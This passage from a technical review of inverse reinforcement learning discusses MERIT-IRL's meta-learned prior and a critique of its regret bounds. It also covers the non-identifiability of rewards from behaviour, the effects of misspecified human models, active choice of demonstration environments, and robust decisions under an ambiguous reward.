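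*Recursive Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ghanem, Howell and colleagues, 2025) speeds up the reward update. Like MERIT-IRL, it adjusts a neural network after every state-action pair, but it takes second-order steps similar to those of a Kalman filter, a standard tool for tracking moving objects. The learner keeps a matrix that records how sharply the past losses curve in each direction, and it takes longer steps in directions where they curve less. Step-by-step updates are possible because the method replaces the likelihood with an upper bound on its negative logarithm that splits into one term per step. Ghanem and colleagues believe theirs is the first method to combine online learning with neural-network costs, although MERIT-IRL had already done so.

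### A prior from fifty related tasks

In the robot and stock-trading experiments, the learner acquired the prior θ̄ from 50 related tasks, which had the same states, actions and dynamics as the new task but experts with different reward functions. For each task j, the learner had one trajectory for training and many more for evaluation. It fitted a reward φ_j to the training trajectory with the same pull towards θ̄, then measured how well φ_j predicted the evaluation trajectories. The best θ̄ makes these predictions most accurate on average. It need not be close to any expert's reward, provided that one trajectory is enough to correct it.

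To improve the prior, the learner follows the slope of the evaluation loss, corrected for the effect of the fitting:

[I + ((1 − γ)/κ) × H_j]⁻¹ × slope of the evaluation loss at φ_j

H_j is the curvature of the loss on the single training trajectory. In directions where H_j is large, that trajectory already determines the reward, so the correction shrinks the change to the prior. In directions where H_j is close to zero, φ_j stays near the prior and the correction applies the full change.

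The exact curvature takes too much computation, so Liu and Zhu omit the part that comes from the policy's response to a change in reward. When the reward is linear in θ, this part is the entire curvature, so the correction disappears. Because of this omission, their convergence theorem for the prior includes a constant error that further training does not remove.

### Robots, stocks and a gunman

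The first experiments used three simulated robots, HalfCheetah, Walker and Hopper, each of which had to hold a target speed. The reward at every step was the negative of the difference between the robot's speed and the target. Liu and Zhu tested the method on ten target speeds per robot, with one expert trajectory of 1,000 steps for each.

In the stock-trading simulation, an investor with $1,000 traded the 30 stocks of the Dow Jones index at their real prices on the 252 trading days of 2021. The investor's reward was the profit minus a penalty for buying stocks with a turbulence index above a personal threshold. The learner had to infer this attitude to risk, again for ten different investors.

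The table gives total rewards, with standard deviations over the ten tasks, after the learner had seen the whole trajectory. The versions without completion compare only the observed steps with the same number of the learner's own steps. The hindsight learner had the prior and could use the complete trajectory from the start.

| Task | MERIT-IRL | No prior | No completion | Neither | Hindsight | Expert |
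|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | −215 ± 54 | −387 ± 153 | −548 ± 41 | −765 ± 104 | −209 ± 37 | −182 ± 28 |
| Walker | −655 ± 103 | −892 ± 157 | −962 ± 112 | −1,349 ± 159 | −648 ± 158 | −634 ± 121 |
| Hopper | −477 ± 32 | −670 ± 54 | −691 ± 93 | −1,112 ± 74 | −456 ± 75 | −422 ± 84 |
| Stock trading | 387 ± 63 | 257 ± 69 | 192 ± 75 | 72 ± 17 | 390 ± 77 | 403 ± 62 |

MERIT-IRL ended close to the hindsight learner on every task. It was already close to the expert after 400 steps in HalfCheetah, 500 in Hopper and 600 in Walker, and by day 140 of 252 in the stock market task. Liu and Zhu point out that a malicious learner could use the method to uncover investors' private preferences.

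In the third experiment, a simulated gunman walked 140 steps from a door to a target in the opposite corner of a building. After 40 steps, the learned reward did not yet show where the target was. After 60, it showed the rough location, and after 80, with 57% of the path observed, the precise one. From then on, the learner's policy reached the target every time.

A score that rises along the trajectory reflects both new evidence and further training, since each new action brings another policy update and gradient step, which improve the fit to actions the learner has already seen. Giving the learner no new actions after step 100 but continuing the updates would separate the two effects.

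### How much comes from the prior and how much from completion

These are the gains in final score from adding each ingredient, with and without the other, based on comparing the four versions of the learner.

| Task | Completion, with the prior | Completion, without the prior | Prior, with completion | Prior, without completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 334 | 378 | 172 | 217 |
| Walker | 308 | 457 | 237 | 387 |
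| Hopper | 214 | 442 | 193 | 421 |
| Stock trading | 194 | 184 | 130 | 120 |

Completion contributed more than the prior on all four tasks. Averaged over the two ways of measuring it, completion's share of the total improvement ranges from 52% (Hopper) to 65% (HalfCheetah), and the prior accounts for the rest. On the robot tasks, each added less when the other was present, so their effects partly overlapped. On the stock market task, their effects were additive.

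The figures for the prior combine two effects, because the versions without a prior lacked the pull towards θ̄ and also started from random parameters instead of θ̄. Testing a learner that starts at θ̄ without the pull would show how much the pull contributes.

The large gain from completion is also surprising for trajectories this long. If the reward's gradient has norm at most C, the learner's gradients with and without completion differ by at most 2Cγᵗ⁺¹/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99, this bound falls below 1% of its initial value by step 500, so the two learners would follow almost the same gradient for the second half of the trajectory. Either γ was much closer to 1 in the experiments, or the later updates were too small to correct the errors from the early ones.

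### Test tasks inside the prior's range

The test tasks came from the middle of the range on which the learner had trained its prior. The robots' target speeds were between 1.5 and 2.0 in testing and between 0 and 3 in training. The investors' turbulence thresholds were between 45 and 50 in testing and between 30 and 60 in training.

A simple guess would therefore have done fairly well. A robot that ignored the expert and aimed for a speed of 1.5, the midpoint of the training range, would miss the true target by 0.25 on average. This would lower its score by at most 250 points over 1,000 steps. If it held that speed as accurately as the expert holds the right one, it would score at least −432 with HalfCheetah, −884 with Walker and −672 with Hopper. These scores beat both learners without completion on all three robots, and are about as good as those of the learner without a prior on Walker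 and Hopper.

MERIT-IRL scored about 200 points above these figures, which suggests that it also learned from the expert's trajectory. But the experiments do not show what happens when the expert has a goal unlike any in the training tasks, such as a speed of 5 or running backwards. The pull towards θ̄ would then oppose the evidence from the trajectory, and observing more of the trajectory would not weaken that pull.

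### A regret bound that an idle learner also meets

Liu and Zhu prove two guarantees. For general rewards, they bound the total local regret over T steps, which is

Σ over t of ‖(1/(t + 1)) × Σ_{i≤t} ∇L_i(θ_t)‖²

Each term is the squared slope of the average loss, as in their work on streaming demonstrations, but here the average covers all the steps so far. The theorem limits the expected total to

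D₁(log T + 1) + D₂√T + D₃√T(log T + 1)

with slightly larger constants than in the underlying lemma. This grows more slowly than T, so the average per step approaches zero. For linear rewards, the ordinary online regret grows at most in proportion to log T.

These rates sound like evidence of learning, but the factor γᵗ in the loss makes them easy to achieve. Consider an idle learner that keeps θ = θ̄ throughout and ignores the expert. The penalty's slope is then zero, and the definition of the loss gives

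∇L_i(θ̄) = γⁱ × [∇V(s_i) − ∇Q(s_i, a_i)]

Liu and Zhu assume that the slope of the reward is never longer than some constant C. V and Q are discounted sums of rewards and entropy, and their slopes are discounted averages of reward slopes, so neither is longer than C/(1 − γ). Hence

‖∇L_i(θ̄)‖ ≤ γⁱ × 2C/(1 − γ)

Adding these up over all the steps so far gives at most 2C/(1 − γ)², because the factors γⁱ sum to less than 1/(1 − γ). Dividing by t + 1 and squaring limits the local regret at step t to

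4C² / ((1 − γ)⁴(t + 1)²)

The series 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … adds up to about 1.645. The idle learner's total local regret is therefore at most

6.6 × C²/(1 − γ)⁴

for a trajectory of any length. The theorem's bound is larger than this from the first step, since D₁ equals 8C²(2 − γ)²/(1 − γ)⁴, which exceeds 8C²/(1 − γ)⁴. A learner that never updates thus satisfies the guarantee for every T. The average slope shrinks because the losses fade, while the learner divides their sum by an ever larger number of steps.

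The same calculation applies to any learner whose parameters stay within a fixed distance of the prior, including MERIT-IRL. Liu and Zhu give this distance as 2C/κ. One inequality in their proof is reversed, but the argument still works with a distance of 2C/(κ(1 − γ)). MERIT-IRL's total local regret is then at most 26.3 × C²/(1 − γ)⁴. This bound has a better rate than the theorem's but is no more informative about learning.

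The guarantee for linear rewards has the same weakness. If there are finitely many actions and the prior's policy gives each of the expert's actions a probability of at least 1%, the idle learner's loss at step t is at most 4.6γᵗ, which sums to at most 46 when γ = 0.9. The best fixed θ cannot have a negative loss, so the idle learner's regret is also at most 46, while the theorem's bound keeps growing with log T.

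The conference slides for the paper omit the factor γᵗ from the loss. Without it, an idle learner with a wrong prior would usually have a total local regret that grows in proportion to T, so a bound of order √T log T would rule out such a learner. But the slides still use the discounted update rule. This update does not follow the gradient of the undiscounted loss, because the values in the middle of the trajectory cancel only if each step includes its factor γⁱ.

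Discounting also limits how much the learner can learn from a long trajectory. With γ = 0.99, the first 100 actions always carry at least 63% of the total weight. If the expert happens to act unusually in those steps, later actions can never fully average out the error.

The theorems also assume that the distribution of the expert's states converges to the discounted share of time spent in each state. This rarely holds as written. The discounted share includes the opening steps, so it can match the long-run distribution only if the expert's starting state already follows that distribution. A gunman who always starts at the door, for example, does not meet this condition. The calculation for the idle learner does not need this assumption.

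### What fast updating leaves open

Fast updating does not help in the shared corridor of the previous section. The learner's policy also leads down the corridor, so the completed trajectory and the learner's own are equally likely to end in either room, and the average gradient is zero.

The prior also does not remove the ambiguity of a single environment. The learner infers the prior from experts' behaviour in the related tasks, without seeing their true rewards, and those tasks all have the same dynamics. Potential shaping does not change any expert's behaviour under these dynamics, so adding more tasks would not help determine the shaping. The prior selects one of the rewards that fit the behaviour, and the penalty keeps the learner's reward near it.

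The experiments could not reveal such an error, because they scored the learned policies under the same dynamics the expert had acted in. A reward with a large shaping term would have received the same scores and could still fail on a robot with longer legs or in a building with an extra door. Liu and Zhu leave to future work the question of when a single trajectory identifies the reward.

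## What no choice of environment can settle

No choice of building could show whether an expert is trying to get more reward or less, although a new building could reveal that a reward function has the wrong shaping term. Every method described so far assumes an answer as part of its model of how the expert turns values into actions. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) examines what a learner can infer without such a model.

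An expert can be described as a pair (p, R), where R is the reward function and the planner p is a rule that turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all of the expert's skill and biases. A pair fits the observed policy π if p(R) = π. Any reward function can belong to a pair that fits, because one possible planner ignores the reward and always returns π.

For any planner p, let −p be the planner that responds to a reward function as p responds to its negative, so that −p(R) = p(−R). Then

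−p(−R) = p(R)

If p maximises reward, −p minimises it. An expert who maximises R therefore acts exactly like one who minimises −R, in every environment.

Even Amin and Singh's gambles cannot show whether the expert is maximising or minimising reward. Their learner estimates a state's value by observing when the expert prefers a gamble to staying. Suppose it finds that a state is worth 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. If it assumed the expert was a minimiser, the same choices would imply a value of 0.7, with the best and worst states swapped. Both interpretations give every action the same probability, so observing the expert never changes the odds between them, and the expected information gain about which is right is zero in every environment.

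This kind of ambiguity matters here because a machine that acts on R does the opposite of one that acts on −R. In physics it would be harmless. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a post by one of the two researchers, points out that we can use either of two theories that always make the same predictions.

The possible loss is large. Suppose rewards lie between −1 and 1, and let R and π′ be the reward function and policy with the largest possible regret. Whatever policy π a machine follows, its regret under R is V*(R) − V(R, π). Its regret under −R is at least V(R, π) − V(R, π′), because the machine could have followed π′ instead. The two add up to at least V*(R) − V(R, π′), the largest possible regret, so at least one of them is at least half that. Armstrong and Mindermann take this bound from work by Everitt and colleagues on corrupted reward signals.

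### Why the simplest explanation fails

When several explanations fit equally well, a natural rule is to prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest program that produces it (its Kolmogorov complexity).

Suppose the shortest program for the expert's policy has 1,000 bits. Anyone who has a fitting pair can get the policy by applying p to R, which takes only a short extra instruction, so no fitting pair can be much shorter than 1,000 bits. Three trivial pairs come close to this minimum:

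- a planner that always returns π, with a reward of zero everywhere,
- a planner that takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever the expert does and 0 for anything else, and
- the negatives of that greedy planner and its reward function.

A machine that adopted the zero reward could do anything. With the greedy planner's reward, it would copy the expert, mistakes included, and with the negative of that reward, it would do anything except what the expert does.

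A sensible pair also has to specify which of the expert's actions are mistakes. If that takes another 200 bits, a prior that halves a pair's probability for every extra bit makes the sensible pair 2²⁰⁰ times less likely than a trivial one. Simplicity also can't separate the sensible pair from its own negative, because the two minus signs add only a few bits.

The claim that sensible pairs are longer is a conjecture, and the result about the negative pair does not depend on it. Armstrong and Mindermann support the conjecture with the example of anchoring, where irrelevant numbers such as the last digits of a social security number change what people will pay for goods. A full description of a person would have to state how strong this effect is and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Judgements about what counts as a mistake also vary between cultures and people, and even with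 the order of the questions.

### Objections to the argument

Program length depends on the programming language, and in some language the sensible pair is the shortest program. But choosing that language would require already knowing which pair is sensible. The results hold for any language in which operations such as applying a planner or reversing a sign are short.

Another objection is that some trivial pairs are slow to run. The greedy planner has to run the expert's whole policy once for every action it compares. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that the zero-reward pair runs as fast as the policy itself, so a penalty on running time does not exclude it. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex would exclude all three trivial pairs, but a pair that combines the zero-reward pair in some states with the greedy pair in the rest could still meet the requirement. The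 requirement would also not exclude the negative of the sensible pair.

Looking inside the expert's head could provide evidence missing from the expert's behaviour. In one of their examples, Alice holds a full house at poker and calls Bob's bet. She may want the money and have worked out that Bob probably has the weaker hand. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and have concluded from his confidence that he has the stronger one. A program that estimates the odds from the cards would point to the first motive, and one that estimates them from Bob's manner would point to the second. But with a human brain, someone would first have to work out which activity represents the cards. We could also watch Alice play when she knows Bob's hand, but this helps only if we assume that she acts sensibly then.

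People infer each other's wishes and often agree about them. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what others want and how they reason, which they call normative assumptions. Some of these are easy to give a learner. For example, the learner at the fork knew that object x was worth 10 and an empty path was worth nothing, so seeing one walk past an empty path to x would rule out a minimiser. A learner would have to assume much more to decide which of a competent person's choices are mistakes.

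Paul Christiano had made a related point in a 2015 essay, *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*. Even with unlimited data on what people do, a learner needs a model of their errors, and building that model is the hard part. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and still misses the deadline after several late nights. The student probably underestimated the work. A learner that instead assumes the student prefers short-term rewards might conclude that the student enjoys writing at night, and delete the draft so that the student can keep writing.

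### How much a slightly wrong model matters

No model of human error will be perfect, so it matters whether a nearly correct one is good enough. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves one pessimistic result and one optimistic result. Both measure the model's error by the KL divergence between the expert's action probabilities and those the model predicts under the same reward.

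The pessimistic result covers environments with continuous actions. For any data set and any assumed model, there is a true expert whose behaviour is arbitrarily close to the model in every state, but for whom the squared error in the inferred reward exceeds half its maximum. The construction changes the expert's behaviour only in a very small region around the actions in the data. In one example, the expert's probability density there is multiplied by a billion if the reward parameter is close to zero. The region is so small that the policy as a whole hardly changes, but the learner misses the evidence in the data about the parameter. Hong and colleagues consider such an expert unlikely in practice.

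The optimistic result assumes that the reward is identifiable and that the logarithm of each action's probability is a strongly concave function of the reward parameters θ, with curvature of at least c. Then

average squared error in θ ≤ (2/c) × average KL divergence

where the divergence is averaged over the states the expert visits. Halving the error in the model thus halves the bound. For particular biases, though, the bounds on the divergence can be very loose. Suppose there are four actions, rewards lie between −1 and 1, and the expert discounts at 0.8 when the learner assumes 0.9. The bound then allows a divergence of 40 nats, although no two such experts can differ by more than about 21.

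The experiments are more informative. On three grids, the learner had to infer the value of a goal from an expert who could also stop at a nearer square worth 1. Moves went astray 30% of the time, and the simulated experts either underestimated this risk or were too impatient. In a spacecraft-landing game, the learner had to infer where the landing pad was from pilots who misjudged the engines or were still learning to fly. In all these tests, small errors in the model led to small errors in the inferred reward.

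Hong and colleagues also collected landings from ten people and trained a policy to imitate them. The people tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The learner modelled the pilot as a mixture of a near-optimal policy and this imitation, and its estimate of the pad's position improved steadily as the imitation's share grew. This is encouraging, but each increase moved the model directly towards the correct one, and the learner had only one number to infer. The researchers could also build the mixture only because they knew where the pad was. Without knowing the reward, nobody can measure how far a model is from the expert in this sense.

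In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Skalse and Abate study exactly which errors each standard model of the expert is robust to. They later characterised the errors that keep the inferred reward within a chosen distance of the true one. Some errors are harmless, such as misjudging how noisy an entropy-regularised expert is, which changes the scale of the inferred reward but not which policies are optimal. Overall, however, they conclude that very mild errors in the model can cause very large errors in the reward.

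The two groups disagree less than it seems, because Hong and colleagues' bound is useful only if c is well above zero. In a direction that behaviour barely reveals, the curvature is close to zero, and a tiny error in the model can shift the estimate a lot.

### Learning the expert's biases from data

Shah and colleagues tested whether a learner could infer the planner as well as the reward. Because of Armstrong and Mindermann's result, they assumed that the expert plans the same way in all similar tasks, and that either the learner knows the true reward in some tasks or the expert is close to optimal.

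They represented the planner with a neural network that imitates a standard planning algorithm. The tasks were random 14-by-14 grids with seven rewarded squares, and the learner received 8,000 policies from a simulated expert. In one version, it also received the rewards behind 7,000 of them. In another, it received no rewards, but the network was first trained to imitate a perfect planner. The experts were perfect, short-sighted, over- or underconfident about where their moves would lead, or tempted by nearby rewards in one of two ways. Each also had a noisy version.

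The table gives the reward a machine earned by planning with the inferred reward function, as a percentage of the maximum, averaged over the six experts in each group.

| How the learner modelled the expert | Experts without noise | Noisy experts |
|---|---|---|
| Learned planner, some rewards known | 87 | 92 |
| Learned planner, started as a perfect one | 87 | 86 |
| Learned planner, random start | 3 | 3 |
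| Network that assumes a perfect expert | 87 | 47 |
| Network that assumes a Boltzmann-rational expert | 75 | 85 |
| Exact planner that assumes a perfect expert | 96 | 48 |

Learning the planner was the safest choice when the learner did not know whether the expert was noisy. But for experts without noise, an exact planner with a partly wrong model of the expert did better than a learned one. Shah and colleagues found that the network's approximations hurt performance more than learning the biases helped. In these grids, a biased expert often still reaches the best square, so assuming a perfect expert does little harm unless the expert is noisy.

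The learner with the random start illustrates Armstrong and Mindermann's argument. On new grids with the same rewards but different walls, it correctly predicted 72% of a perfect expert's moves, more than any other method, but its inferred reward earned only 3% of the maximum. The exact planner predicted only 26% of the moves, partly because several moves were often equally good, but its reward earned 98%. Accurate predictions in new environments therefore do not prove that the learner has found the right reward.

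### Whether choosing environments makes a wrong model worse

An active learner can be more robust to small errors in its model than a passive one. In the earlier example with two rooms, the true and false rewards' predictions differed by about nine percentage points on the slippery floor, so the false reward would fit better only if the expert's behaviour deviated from the true reward's prediction by more than about 4.5 points. On the floor that was almost the same as the level one, the predictions differed by 0.2 points, so a deviation of 0.1 points would be enough to make the false reward fit better. In Hong and colleagues' terms, a well-chosen environment raises c.

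But choosing efficiently can also hide a larger error. Suppose object y at the fork is worth 3. The expert is perfect except that it discounts at 0.8 per step, while the learner assumes 0.9. The expert then takes y when x is at least six steps farther away. As before, the learner starts with x nine steps farther away and chooses the next fork after seeing the result.

| Extra steps to x | Expert takes | What the learner infers |
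|---|---|---|
| 9 | y | y is worth 5 or 7 |
| 5 | x | y is not worth 7 |
| 6 (never tried) | y | y is worth 7 |

After two demonstrations, the learner is certain that y is worth 5. Every other fork now has an expected information gain of zero, so the learner stops. The expert's choice at the fork with six extra steps would have contradicted this conclusion and shown that the model was wrong. A learner that chose forks at random would eventually have found the contradiction. An active learner can guard against this error by using a few demonstrations in environments where it believes it can already predict the expert.

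A learner can infer the expert's discount factor from the forks, but not whether the expert's impatience is a preference or a mistake. The learner would still have to decide whether a machine acting for the expert should reproduce that impatience or correct it.

Hong and colleagues' bound averages the model's error over the states that the expert visits, and an active learner influences which states those are. The average therefore rises if people behave least like the model in the environments that the learner finds most informative. Choices between nearly equal options are one such case, because a slight bias can change which option a person picks.

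Villin and colleagues prove a bound for imperfect experts in an appendix. They assume that some reward function close to the true one explains the expert's behaviour in every environment, as when a demonstrator is slightly mistaken about the aim of the task. The learner then infers the mistaken reward. The bound on the learner's regret is the usual one plus a term proportional to the expert's own regret, which more demonstrations cannot reduce. Choosing environments does not make this worse, because the learner's model is exactly right for the mistaken reward.

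The impatient expert breaks this assumption. At the forks with x, the expert acts as if y were worth between 5.3 and 5.9. If the expert can instead choose between y and a third object worth 2 and two steps nearer, it takes the third object, because the extra steps reduce y's value to 3 × 0.8² = 1.92. The learner then concludes that y is worth less than 2.5. No single value of y explains both choices, so the bound does not apply.

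Testing whether people err more in the environments that a learner selects requires experiments with human demonstrators. Amin and Singh, Bajgar and colleagues, Kleine Büning and colleagues, and Villin and colleagues used simulated experts to test their methods for choosing demonstrations. Hong and colleagues studied ten human pilots but fixed the landscapes in advance. He and Dragan's system chose environments for 14 human experts, but these experts wrote reward functions instead of demonstrating. None of these studies used a language model as the expert.

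### Acting well when the reward stays ambiguous

A machine must still act if no further demonstrations are available. In *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) object to the common practice of picking any reward function consistent with the demonstrations and treating it as the true one. They propose choosing the option with the smallest worst-case loss across all consistent reward functions.

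The two approaches and the older approach of planning for the average reward give different answers at the fork from the first section. There, x is eight steps away and y is two steps away, and the machine has to act without knowing whether y is worth 1, 3, 5 or 7.

| How the machine decides | Chance that it goes to y | Largest possible loss | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks the consistent reward with y worth 7 | 100% | 3.49 | 1.41 |
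| Minimises the largest loss | 28% | 0.98 | 0.64 |
| Plans for the average reward | 0% | 1.37 | 0.34 |

Hedging against the worst case lowers the largest possible loss by 0.39 compared with planning for the average, but nearly doubles the average loss.

Lazzati and Metelli developed an algorithm for a related task, estimating how strongly a person prefers one policy to another. It finds the smallest and largest differences in return under any reward function consistent with the data, and reports the midpoint. In their example, a driver on a three-lane road values three kinds of object, and the learner has one demonstration and five comparisons. The possible differences range from −0.62 to 1.02. The algorithm reports 0.2, which is at most 0.82 from the truth, while an arbitrary consistent reward could be off by as much as 1.64. The true difference was 0.39, but because the range includes zero,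 the learner could not be sure which policy the driver preferred. A learner can use the width of the range to judge whether it needs more data before it acts.

Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, return to averaging. They think worst-case choices can be too cautious and are often hard to compute. But they also find that the usual average, which treats all reward functions within fixed limits as equally likely, makes some policies more likely than others before the learner has seen anything. Suppose one door ends the episode and another leads to a room with two more actions, and each action has its own reward between −1 and 1. With a discount factor of 0.9, the uniform prior gives a 62% chance that a perfect expert takes the second door, because the expert can pick the better of the two actions behind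 it.

Lazzati and Metelli instead use priors that favour no policy the expert might demonstrate. They derive a formula for the average reward, or centroid, of a bounded part of the consistent set, and the learner plans with that reward. Treating all policies as equally likely is an assumption about experts, and a learner with better knowledge of people should use that knowledge instead.

Both methods also need a model of the expert to determine which reward functions are consistent with the expert's behaviour. If a learner gave equal weight to an expert who maximises R and one who minimises −R, the average reward would be zero, and every policy would look equally good. Minimising the largest loss would not help much either, because under R or −R the learner could still lose at least half the difference between the best and worst policy.
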